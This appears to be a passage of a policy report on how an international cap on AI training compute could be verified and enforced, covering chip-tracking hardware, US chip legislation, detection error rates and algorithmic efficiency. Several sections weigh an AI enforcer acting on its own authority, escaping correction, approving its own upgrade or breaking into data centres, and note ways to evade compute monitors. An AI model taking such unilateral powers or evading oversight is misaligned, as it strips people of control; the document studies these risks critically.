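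**Limits on connections between chips.** This mechanism targets large training runs more directly, because in ordinary large-scale training the chips must constantly share results. After each step they combine the parameter adjustments they have calculated, which means exchanging about 200 gigabytes of data for a model with 100 billion parameters. Chips joined by fast links can do this in less than a second. One proposal would allow fast links only within a fixed group, or "pod", and hold traffic to the outside below one gigabyte per second. If each pod had to send its 200 gigabytes through a single link at that speed, every exchange would take more than three minutes, and the exchanges in a run of 100,000 steps would take about 230 days.

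A pod could still run finished models and train small ones, so the limit would not affect most ordinary research, and enforcing it would not require reading users' data. Nobody yet makes chips with such a limit, and Ansari calls the on-chip version speculative. Limiting cluster size from outside the chip, through the data centre's network, is closer to practical use. Training methods that need much less communication have already made both kinds of limit less useful.

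**Signed records of a training run** let an inspector check how a developer made a model. During training, the chips regularly save a copy of the model's parameters and compute a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the copy. Later the developer hands over the full record, and inspectors replay parts of the run to check whether the claimed training data and settings produce each saved copy from the one before. Replaying 1 per cent of a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about seven hours on 1,000 H100s.

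The researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that inspectors examine the logs of only a sample of chips. If a fraction f of the chips took part in an undeclared run, and inspectors choose k chips at random, the chance that they pick at least one of those is about

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If one chip in ten was used in a prohibited run, inspectors who check 29 chips at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If one in a hundred was used, they need to check about 300. Sampling therefore suits a cap on large runs, which occupy many chips. It works only if inspectors can recognise a false log, and Shavit left the development of provably secure and efficient methods for this to future work. The logs do not stop a run, though an enforcer could make the next licence depend on them.

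**Secure enclosures.** A sealed case would hold the AI chip and a second processor that monitors all instructions and data going in or out. The best-known design, FlexHEG, could count operations without double-counting, sign records of the work and refuse tasks that break a rule. If someone opened the case, it would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. Petrie and his co-authors are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to compromise on security and think strong physical protection could take several years. Nobody has published how much the second processor would slow the chip.

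### Telling training from inference

A cap on training has to exempt inference. A model with 100 billion parameters, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, uses 10²⁴ FLOP to process 5 trillion tokens. If the enforcer counted every operation towards MIRI's cap, a popular service would exceed the cap just by answering its users.

Training and inference usually leave different physical traces. In training, thousands of chips work in step and exchange large amounts of data at regular intervals, so their power use and network traffic rise and fall together. Inference mostly runs on small groups of chips that exchange little data, and its load varies with the number of users. It also tends to be limited by how fast a chip can read its memory, because a model writes its answer one token at a time. A monitor can measure all this from outside, so it can usually tell training from inference without knowing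 what the chips are computing.

Ansari reports that software classifiers trained on such signals have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. Even at that accuracy, most of the jobs flagged could be inference if training is rare. Suppose a group of data centres runs 10,000 large jobs in a month, 100 of them training and the rest inference, and the classifier mislabels 5 per cent of each kind. It will find 95 of the training jobs and wrongly flag 495 inference jobs. This would be useful as a first filter, but an enforcer who halted every flagged job would mostly shut down legal services. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on users who are trying to avoid them.

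Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from inference. In the previous section's example, more than three-quarters of the work went into generating the model's attempts, which is physically the same as inference. If the cap counts this generation as training, the enforcer has to know whether the output was later used to train a model, and power and network readings don't show that.

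Confidential computing might settle such cases. It isolates a job inside the chip so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip can issue a signed statement about the job, for example that total training compute stayed below a threshold. Ansari judged the existing versions better suited to checking single chips than whole training runs. Barnett writes that if states don't trust any of these methods, they could open all their workloads to inspection or, as a last resort, switch off their chips and let rivals confirm it. Switching them off would also end the useful inference that a narrow cap is meant to preserve.

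### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari's taxonomy rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that production systems or functional prototypes exist, and "near-term" means that only engineering work remains. A mechanism that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one is only a concept. Some mechanisms appear more than once because a simple version is more developed than a secure one.

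| Rating | Finding out what chips do | Proving what a developer claims | Restricting use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud billing records; workload classification with cooperative users; coarse power monitoring; analysis of trade data | On-site inspection | Refusing cloud customers; export controls; licensing based on developers' reports; limits on chipmaking equipment |
| Near-term | Classification that withstands evasion; identity checks on customers; location checks by software; chip registry | Signed reports from existing commercial chips | Limits on cluster size from outside the chip; full control of chip production |
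| Requires R&D | Metering on the chip; tamper-resistant location hardware | Confidential proof of a workload; signed training records; FlexHEG claims; signed reports that withstand a state | Off-switches in the chip; remote disabling; licences enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | | Large runs that start only with several parties' cryptographic approval | Connection limits built into the chip; remote disabling that states would accept |

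Ansari based the ratings on published work, not new tests, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Most of the mechanisms in the top row depend on somebody's cooperation or on physical access. An enforcer could use them today to find large clusters and send inspectors, but not to count FLOP that a developer wants to hide. Ansari makes the same point about treaties, saying that the mechanisms they need most are among the least mature.

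Ansari also argues that the hardware does not have to be tamper-proof. To deter companies and criminal groups, it only has to make cheating cost more than complying. A state with specialised laboratories can probably defeat the protection on a few chips, but not cheaply on thousands. For states, the aim is therefore to make tampering leave evidence that an inspector can find later. This standard comes from nuclear inspection, where governments have time to argue over the evidence and respond. It works less well for a protective AI, because evidence found after a dangerous rival has finished training comes too late.

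### Six layers of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, look for combinations of methods that would work even against a state determined to hide a violation. They divide the task in two. Inspectors must check that the work developers declare follows the rules, and they must also check that nobody is doing undeclared work, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. Six largely independent layers would contribute:

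1. Security features in the chips log what the chips do.
2. Network taps copy the data passing between chips, so that a trusted computer can compare it with the declared work.
3. Sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, show how much computing a site has done in total.
4. Whistleblower programmes encourage staff to report violations.
5. Inspectors interview the staff.
6. Intelligence agencies look for violations by their own means.

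The third layer works like an audit. If a site's power use implies 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, and its declared jobs add up to 7 × 10²³, the operator has to explain the other 3 × 10²³. Inspectors also rerun parts of the declared jobs to check that they are genuine. Baker and colleagues say that some taps and sensors could be added to chips already in use, which makes these layers especially valuable while most chips have no secure meter. The taps and sensors would need extensive vetting, since they could otherwise leak a site's secrets.

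Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but they expect that violators could get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could start much sooner, though it is unclear how well they would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. An AI enforcer could read sensors and logs directly and far faster than human inspectors, but it would still need people willing to talk to it.

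The plan covers runs that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s working for two months at 40 per cent of peak speed perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so even a run near the bottom of that range is about four times MIRI's cap. Enforcing that cap would require finding smaller runs than these layers are meant to catch.

### Chip tracking in US law and in practice

The Chip Security Act, the leading chip security bill in the United States, addresses smuggling, not the size of training runs. It was introduced in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). In June 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced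 data-centre chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be a location check like those described above, a periodic inspection, or a reliable company's statement that all its chips are accounted for. The department could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, which would amount to a partial registry.

A stricter earlier text, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), would have required a mechanism permitting location verification before export. The newer one does not direct the department to require kill switches, locks tied to location or physical changes to the hardware, and it does not extend the requirements to chips inside the United States. That exclusion makes sense in a law against smuggling, but a cap with the same exclusion would miss American developers, who train many of the most capable models. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the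 Chip Security Act* that the word "periodic" is another weakness, because owners who know when inspectors are coming can move things first.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would cost only $12 million between 2026 and 2031 and require ten more federal employees. Ten people can't inspect data centres around the world, so the scheme would rely heavily on exporters' own reports.

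As of 4 December 2026, the bill was not yet law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders had agreed to put it in the defence bill with two other chip measures, and that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval they needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

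Industry and some lawmakers disagreed about whether chip tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could track the chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia largely settled the matter on 30 November 2026 by announcing that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its tracking service, Fleet Intelligence, which was optional when Nvidia described it in December 2025.

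Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, roughly as many as one very large training cluster uses. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia has not said when the new requirement will start or what happens to companies that decline. According to Converge Digest, the software reads data from the chips without changing how they are set up, and its signed proof of a chip's identity works only on the two newest generations. The H100 is older, so an enforcer would have to rely on weaker evidence for the H100s already in use, even though Brass and Aarne thought the chip's existing security features could support a signed location check.

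### Chips outside the system

Chips already sold are the most immediate gap. Barnett replies that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, so governments could find the bulk of it and move smaller clusters into monitored sites. But whether a cap holds depends on the absolute number of missing chips, and ten thousand untracked H100s, a tiny part of the world's supply, would together exceed MIRI's cap in three days.

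Smuggling adds to that number, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged in a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that it happens. The proposed remedies are location checks, sale records and customs data, which should at least make large-scale smuggling harder. Ansari cites some earlier assessments that found relatively little diversion of chips, but they concerned export controls, which can work even if a few thousand chips get through.

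Military sites are harder to monitor because a state may refuse inspections, leaving its rivals unable to rule out a secret cluster. Baker and colleagues propose using devices that both sides have examined and that reveal only whether the rules were followed. Infrared imaging can detect the heat of an undeclared data centre, but not what its chips are doing. For states that refuse all cooperation, Barnett mentions diplomatic and economic pressure or the threat of force, and thinks these might be enough if there are only a few such states. Exempting military sites would be especially dangerous to a protective AI, since a military has the money to build a rival and a reason to keep it secret.

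A country might also make its own chips outside the monitored supply chain. The usual answer is to restrict the machines and materials that advanced factories need. Barnett notes that new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. Assessments of China's progress that Ansari collected range from "generations behind" in key equipment to near parity in some designs. Restrictions may also speed up domestic chipmaking. In a game-theoretic model that Ansari cites, excessively strict export controls can encourage a rival to innovate. China has already denounced the measures now before Congress as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). If a cap also bound the United States, China might have less reason to evade it.

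Replacing existing chips with secure ones would take years. One estimate in Ansari's review is that chips with secure meters and licences would take five and a half to eight years to become widespread, including 18 months to four years of development. A protective AI might shorten the design work, but factories would still have to make the new chips and owners would have to install them. In the meantime, an enforcer could use software location checks, inspections and devices attached to older chips. Ansari warns that chip production may spread to more countries in that time, which would leave governments unable to require secure chips once the designs were ready.

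## What it would take for an AI to enforce the cap

Enforcing a cap takes six steps: keep an inventory of chips, gather signals about how they are used, judge whether a run breaks the cap, choose a response, intervene, and correct mistakes. An AI has clear advantages over human inspectors in the first two steps because it can read far more than they can. In the later steps, its main advantage is speed, and it needs much more dangerous powers.

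### Inventory and inspection

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues shows how people would keep the inventory. Within 120 days, each member state would find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, move it to a declared facility, and send a register of its chips to the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's inspectorate. States would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed.

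Ninety days is a long time when 100,000 H100s can reach MIRI's cap in seven hours. An AI could continuously compare the register with sales, shipments and electricity use, and look for anything the register leaves out. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that data centres match their declared designs, so that nobody can hide a cluster in an extra room, and searching news reports and social media for signs of secret construction. This takes a lot of tedious reading, which AI systems are good at. But to do it everywhere, the AI would need standing access to customs, company and electricity records in every country, including countries that distrust its makers.

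Human inspectors fall even further behind when they have to examine the training runs themselves. Under the treaty, anyone planning a run above 10²² FLOP must hand over all the training code and data, along with an estimate of the compute. A run at the 10²⁴ cap could train a model of 10 billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens, or perhaps 12 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 90,000 years to read them all.

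An AI could read all the training data, but if it were as large as the model being trained, this would add a third to the run's compute, because training on a token takes three times as much compute as processing it. In practice, the AI would probably read a sample.

An AI might also keep secrets better than a person. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that an AI examine code and commands on site and report only whether the facility is making a forbidden kind of model. They call the idea speculative but increasingly plausible. The AI's operators can erase its memory of any trade secrets it has seen, which isn't possible with a human inspector. Until they do, anyone who broke into the AI could steal the most valuable secrets of every developer and military it inspects, including methods for getting more out of small training runs.

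### Judging whether a run breaks the cap

The treaty presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence, so inspectors need not prove what the developer intended. They still have to establish that the run exceeded the limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a state in control of its own data centres might make training hard to distinguish from inference. Violators will also be rare, which makes alerts from even a very accurate detector hard to act on.

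Suppose, for illustration, that the world has 20,000 clusters large enough to matter, and one of them is running a forbidden job. A detector flags 99 per cent of violators and wrongly flags 1 per cent of lawful clusters, which is much better than the classifiers in Ansari's review. It will almost certainly flag the violator, along with about 200 lawful clusters. The chance that any one flagged cluster is the violator is

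0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 199.99) ≈ 0.5 per cent

If the AI shut down every cluster it flagged, it would close about 200 lawful ones to stop one violator. If it screened every cluster monthly, it would make about 2,400 wrongful shutdowns a year, and in many months there might be no violator to find.

An AI that cared only about preventing catastrophes might shut down everything it flags anyway. That is worthwhile, in expectation, whenever a missed violation would do more than about 200 times as much harm as a wrongful shutdown. A violation that could lead to a pandemic would easily meet that condition. So even an AI with a narrow mandate can be very quick to shut things down. Its makers would have to give it some reason to weigh the harm from false alarms, or limit what it may do after a single alarm.

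Requiring more than one test before a shutdown helps a great deal, if the tests make independent errors:

| Tests a cluster must fail | Chance of flagging the violator | Lawful clusters wrongly flagged | Chance that a flagged cluster is the violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 200 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 98% | 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 97% | 0.02 | 98% |

In practice, different tests often make the same errors. If an unusual inference service has a power draw that resembles training, its network traffic may well resemble training too, since power meters and network monitors measure the same chips doing the same work. Visiting the site or rerunning part of the job is a better second test, but it takes longer.

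How long the enforcer can wait depends on the size of the cluster. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 1,000 H100s take 29 days to reach MIRI's cap, so inspectors could visit and the owner could appeal before any shutdown. With 100,000 H100s, the enforcer has seven hours at most, so any appeal would have to come after the shutdown.

### Stopping a run and correcting mistakes

Hearing the appeal after the shutdown is tolerable if the shutdown is only a pause, because developers can resume a paused run from the last saved copy of the model. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a day's pause costs the owner of 1,000 H100s about $48,000. Pausing 200 such clusters for a day costs roughly $10 million, which an enforcer could afford to pay in compensation. Interrupting inference by mistake may do more damage, because a hospital that relies on a model can't catch up the next day.

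Under the treaty, people decide whether to intervene. Inspectors from the United States and China must both approve in writing any run above 10²² FLOP, so either country can stop a run before it starts. The technical body can also order a pause if a model shows worrying abilities. Searching a suspicious site is harder because the treaty's Executive Council must approve these "challenge inspections" by consensus, and at first its only members are the United States and China. That seems to let either country block searches of its own sites. The main reason to give an AI authority to act alone is that no government could block it, but governments would refuse mainly for that same reason.

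The powers an AI needs to intervene depend on who resists. If chips need licences to run, it only has to withhold a signature, although holding a key that can switch off most of the world's AI chips is already a great deal of power. If owners have disabled the licensing, or the chips never had it, the AI must cut the electricity, break into the computers or destroy the hardware. An AI that can break into any data centre can presumably also break into power grids, and so could cause one of the catastrophes it is meant to prevent.

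Correcting mistakes requires a judge other than the AI that made them, because the same model would probably repeat the error. Human judges will get used to releasing everyone, perhaps including the violator, if 200 alarms are false for every true one, or to agreeing with the AI if three tests make it right 98 per cent of the time. A rival may also try to deceive or bribe anyone who can reverse a shutdown, so releasing a very large cluster should probably require more than one person's approval.

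### Three possible enforcers

States could enforce the cap themselves. Under the treaty they would start with diplomacy and sanctions, deny AI chips to countries that did not join, and disrupt a forbidden project if nothing else worked. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary halt would hold, because militaries want the abilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

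"Superintelligence Strategy" relies on the threat of sabotage instead, and calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state tries to build an AI that would let it dominate the others, or that it might lose control of, its rivals disable the project. Because every state expects this, none gets far. Rivals start with spying, then turn to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. If that isn't enough, they escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then to missiles, and then to wider hostilities.

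Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers are already in this position, because data centres are easy to attack. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building above ground, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. To keep the standoff from becoming a war, they want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a site that only serves consumers. They do not intend the standoff to last for decades.

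MAIM has no numerical limit. A project becomes a target when a rival state judges it threatening, and a compute cap could make that judgement more predictable. But the threat of sabotage works best against huge, conspicuous projects, and a developer with 1,000 H100s can pass MIRI's cap in a month without appearing to be making a bid for world domination. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, considers MAIM interesting and far from crazy if its assumptions hold. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks it looks dangerously unstable, partly because it depends on countries failing to develop good defences.

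MAIM would also be a serious obstacle to building a protective AI. Under this theory, superpowers will not accept falling far behind in AI. If one state alone were building a protective AI with a wide lead over every other system, the others would have a strong reason to sabotage it before it was finished.

In a second arrangement, states keep the power to act and use AI to inspect. Each side could bring its own AI, and a disagreement between them would be a reason to send human inspectors. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention joint off-switches, which would let several states shut a project down together. But officials may have only a few hours to respond, so states could let the AI impose a short pause that lapses unless people confirm it.

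The third possibility is an AI that acts on its own authority. It doesn't need two governments to agree, and it can keep enforcing the cap if an election or a coup brings in a government that wants to leave the treaty. Carlsmith raises this danger for any long halt. But to enforce the cap in a country that refuses, the AI must be able to overcome that country's defences, which may include nuclear weapons. AI inspectors working for governments would probably do almost as well against private companies and criminal groups. Acting alone makes a real difference only when the violator is a government, which is also when enforcement is most likely to start a war.

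### Whether a limited AI could do it

Writers on AI safety disagree about whether a limited AI could impose a cap on people who resist. Turchin thought his Narrow AI Nanny, which would lack general intelligence, might be able to. One of his examples is the machine Alan Turing built to help break the German Enigma cipher. It could do nothing else, yet it gave the Allies a large advantage. They could be fairly sure of this advantage because Germany never stopped using Enigma, although it made the cipher harder to break during the war.

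Most of the power in Turchin's plan comes from the money, sensors and nuclear weapons of the state that owns the AI. If the AI could find a way for that state to win a nuclear war, the state might never have to fight one, since a convincing demonstration could force its enemies to accept inspections. Turchin also warned that a state that overestimated its advantage might start a world war, and that corrupt officials might use the system for their own profit.

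In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that no weak system can perform a pivotal act. Nobody can currently stop all the other AI developers, because they don't want to stop and are about as strong as anyone who would try to make them. An AI that changed this would have to do things that people could not have worked out for themselves. Yudkowsky thinks such an AI would be strong enough to kill everyone, so its builders would have to design it not to, as engineers have to keep a nuclear core from melting down.

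He also doubted that they could give it only the useful skills, since whatever lets a system drive red cars will let it drive blue ones. They would also have to hurry, because he expected five more groups to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* adds that most goals give a capable AI some reason to kill people if it finds an easy and reliable way, because people are a potential threat and use resources it could use for something else.

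Much of this disagreement depends on what people have done before the AI starts work. If the major powers have agreed on a cap and moved their chips into declared buildings, the enforcer mostly has to read meters, logs and code, and a narrow system may well be good enough. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't apply to that job, because the governments have already agreed, but it does apply to an AI that has to stop unwilling ones. Turchin's plan avoids that problem only by having a nuclear power take over the world first. Narrow AI might be able to police the cap after the takeover, but he gives little reason to think it could carry out the takeover itself, and he concedes that a perfect model of such a conflict is unlikely without general AI.

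### Critch's objection: fear and racing

The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone carries it out. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he accepts that AGI is dangerous and that if other projects continue, one will probably build an unsafe version. But he denies that the first group with a safe AGI should therefore use it to shut the others down by hacking, sabotage, mass media campaigns or threats.

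When a company has such a plan, he argues, other companies find out, for instance from staff who change jobs. They fear for their property and even their physical safety, and take more risks to get there first. The company also has to recruit people willing to attack outsiders, who will find it hard to trust one another as the company grows. If they build the AI, they will feel pressure to use it quickly, before anyone can stop them.

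Critch would prefer developers to show alarming capabilities to influential outsiders, who could then support regulation. He agrees that humanity should have ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but he does not want AI companies to plan them. His follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), describes a scenario in which many states and companies each build part of a network of these devices, which would shut down any equipment that appeared to be running a rogue AI. Because they would build it piece by piece, nobody would have to fear that a single group was about to change the world.

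Some readers replied that people plan pivotal acts because they have little hope of persuading institutions. One of them wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. There is some historical support for their pessimism. The world has no general ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though that hazard is easier to understand than the risk from AI and far less money depends on the research. Another reader saw the choice as a matter of degree, since a group with less technical ability needs more political ability, and vice versa.

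Yudkowsky asked who would run Critch's network, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He thought the proposal sounded less frightening than burning all GPUs mainly because it was vaguer. These are good questions, but they are at least as hard to answer for an AI that acts on its own authority to enforce a cap. Critch claims that the cooperative route is safer and more practical than a single act by a single institution, but he does not predict that it will succeed.

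A published cap would remove some of the fear, because developers who stayed below it would know that nobody intended to attack them. It could still make the race worse. If a company announces that its AI will impose a cap, every competitor has a reason to finish its largest run before the cap takes effect. A treaty announced in advance might cause a similar rush, but it would not leave one of the competitors in charge afterwards.

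### The protective AI's own training

Even under a treaty, the developers of the protective AI may need an exemption to train it above the cap, because they will want to correct its faults and keep it ahead of rivals while everyone else's methods improve. If nobody else may train anything so large, the exemption gives them a monopoly on the most capable AI.

The draft treaty's provision for exceptions might cover this. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body permit runs above the cap for any activity that its Director-General considers safe, unless a member of the Executive Council vetoes the permission. But someone would have to show that a more capable protective AI would be safe, and MIRI wants a treaty because it thinks nobody knows how to show that. The old version's good record would be only weak evidence, because training changes an AI's parameters and the new version might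 interpret its mandate differently.

Finding someone to approve the upgrade is also difficult. Within one country, as Carlsmith points out, a company can submit its safety case to a regulator that builds no AI itself, just as an aircraft maker submits its designs to an aviation authority. Rival states have no neutral regulator. If an international body has Chinese staff, the United States will assume that any secret it shows them will reach Beijing, where it could speed up an illegal project. Carlsmith therefore expects it to be hard to separate the power to approve AI development from the power that comes with owning the AI. Whoever owned the protective AI, the strongest system in the world, might also decide when to make it stronger.

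States could share the whole design of an upgrade to the protective AI, but the leading country would then give up its lead. They could instead use an AI evaluator that reveals only its verdict, but the most capable evaluator would probably be the protective AI itself, which should not approve its own upgrade. At a minimum, the old version should stay in charge while people test the new one, and more than one government should be able to veto the replacement.

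People also have to decide who can change the cap. Lowering it puts more developers under the enforcer's authority, even if the enforcer's mandate stays the same. In the treaty, the Director-General serves a four-year term, and the Council can end it at any time. The Director-General may change the thresholds immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. An AI could safely have a similar emergency power only if the rules also stopped it from making the same change again after it lapsed. It should have no power to raise the limit for itself.

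Because the Council needs consensus, either the United States or China could keep the cap in place indefinitely. Carlsmith suggests sunset clauses, under which restrictions end unless someone renews them, and oversight by several independent bodies. A sunset clause would make it harder for an enforcer to entrench itself, but a rival willing to wait would know when the cap could expire and could have its chips ready by then.

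### A flawed enforcer with no rival

All these rules assume that the protective AI follows them. It can do its job only if no other AI can overpower it, so no other AI could correct it if it went wrong. People would have to notice the problem and switch it off, but by then they might depend on it for most of their information about the world's data centres.

The AI could fail even without a bad motive. Turchin worried that centralised surveillance systems often have a blind spot at the centre, and an AI that watched every laboratory except its own would have one. An intruder could also take control of it. Readers of Critch's follow-up disagreed about whether any monitor could keep out a superhuman hacker. One thought it possible with code that nobody can modify, several computers that compare their results, and very few outside connections. Another replied that a detector of rogue AI has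 to process large amounts of untrusted data and accept regular updates, which gives an attacker ways in.

Both may be right about different parts of the system. Recognising forbidden training is complicated, and the software that does it will need updates as methods change. The switch that stops the chips can be much simpler. If designers keep the two apart, someone who takes over the detector can raise false alarms or suppress true ones, but can't change the rules of the switch, such as how long a pause lasts.

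Several enforcers could also check one another. Suppose three AIs, each as accurate as the detector in the earlier example, vote on all 20,000 clusters, and a shutdown takes two votes. If they err independently, they will wrongly shut down about 6 lawful clusters instead of 200, and their chance of catching the violator rises from 99 to 99.97 per cent. However, AIs trained by similar methods on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. And if one of the three is strong enough to restrain a faulty protective AI, it could also defeat a sound one, so its makers would have to be as sure of it as they were of the protective AI.

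## How better algorithms weaken a fixed threshold

Even an enforcer that makes no mistakes will fail if models below the cap become dangerous. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of training compute. Better model designs, training procedures and data can all raise this ratio of capability to compute, which researchers call algorithmic efficiency.

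### How long a fixed cap lasts

Suppose that training a dangerous AI takes R FLOP today, that the cap is T FLOP, and that better methods divide the compute needed by g every year. After t years, the dangerous AI takes R ÷ gᵗ FLOP. The cap fails when that number has fallen to T, which happens after

t = log(R ÷ T) ÷ log(g)

years. The ratio R ÷ T is the cap's safety margin.

| Safety margin (R ÷ T) | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
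|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |
| 10,000 | 8.4 years | 4 years | 2.2 years |

If training a dangerous AI would take 10²⁶ FLOP today, MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is 100 times lower than that, and better algorithms would close the gap in one to four years. Lowering the cap another hundredfold, to 10²² FLOP, would only double that time, and it would forbid runs that a single H100 could finish in less than ten months.

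Nobody knows R, but a mistake about it has a limited effect. If the dangerous AI needs a tenth of the compute that the people setting the cap believed, the cap lasts one year less at g = 10. g matters more, since every lifetime in the table is almost four times as long at g = 3 as at g = 60.

The formula also assumes that g stays constant, which can't be true forever. At g = 3, a cap would need a margin of about 10⁹⁵ to last through the 200 years of Goertzel's Nanny. Any method of producing a dangerous AI must need some minimum amount of compute, and a cap below that minimum would never fail. Nobody knows what the minimum is, so a cap's designers can't count on it.

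### Estimates of how fast efficiency rises

The usual historical figure comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 by their loss on a few standard collections of text. They started with a scaling law that relates loss to the number of parameters N and training tokens D, assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token a constant percentage more effective every year, and fitted those percentages to the data.

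Because training compute is about 6ND, savings in parameters (N) and tokens (D) multiply. If the parameters and tokens needed for a given loss each fell by 40 per cent a year, the compute needed would fall each year to 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent, of the previous year's level. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed halves about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. A halving time of eight months corresponds to g = 2^(12/8), or about 2.8.

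This estimate covers only pre-training and ends in 2023. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Anson Ho, the lead author, has since acknowledged that correcting for this could make the estimated growth as much as nine times slower.

Aaron Scher, lead author of MIRI's draft treaty, got much higher numbers with a simpler method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher sorted models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each level of ability, Scher fitted a line through the first model to reach it and each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before it. The slope of the line gives g for that level. The median across levels was 16, and an average that gave more weight to the levels with better data was about 60.

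The individual lines implied improvements ranging from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, so a few unusual models can strongly affect the result. As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it despite using roughly a tenth of the training compute. A tenfold reduction in that time works out to about 40-fold a year.

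One reader objected that the method's results are too scattered to be reliable, and that newer models score well partly because their developers train them with the benchmarks in mind. But the reader agreed that 3 is too low for what Scher was measuring. Their practical disagreement was small, since for September 2026 Scher forecast a 20-fold saving over the year and the reader forecast about 13-fold.

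Other methods give intermediate or lower figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also led by Ho, puts many benchmarks on a common scale and then separates the effect of compute from that of better methods. Its main estimate is 6, but the separation relies on only 12 models from Meta's Llama series. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, gives about 3, based on the price of running open models after dividing out the fall in hardware prices. This is only indirect evidence about a cap, because it concerns the cost of using models rather than training them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

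Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) reviews the evidence and estimates the figure at about 10, with an 80 per cent chance that it lies between 2 and 50. The estimate includes progress in post-training, which most earlier estimates capture poorly. Ho called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and acknowledged that the range might change.

| Estimate | Evidence | g | Stated range |
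|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss of language models, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64, after a later update of the data |
| *The Price of Progress* | Prices of running open models | 3 | |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Many benchmarks on one scale | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Ho's 2026 review | Earlier estimates, adjusted for post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| Scher | The most efficient models at each level of ability, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60; best guess 20 | 2 to 200 |

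Much of the difference comes from what counts as progress. Ho doubts that better algorithms alone could make training ten times as efficient each year. Almost six years separate OpenAI's GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3, so at that rate the newer model's methods would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two have fairly similar designs. Ho thinks a large part of the gain comes from better training data, including data that other models wrote.

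Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's output, can greatly reduce the compute needed for training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with about 3 per cent of the training compute. That thirtyfold reduction disappears if the enforcer also counts the teacher's training compute, so the rules for counting compute behind synthetic data affect how long the cap stays effective as well as who breaks it.

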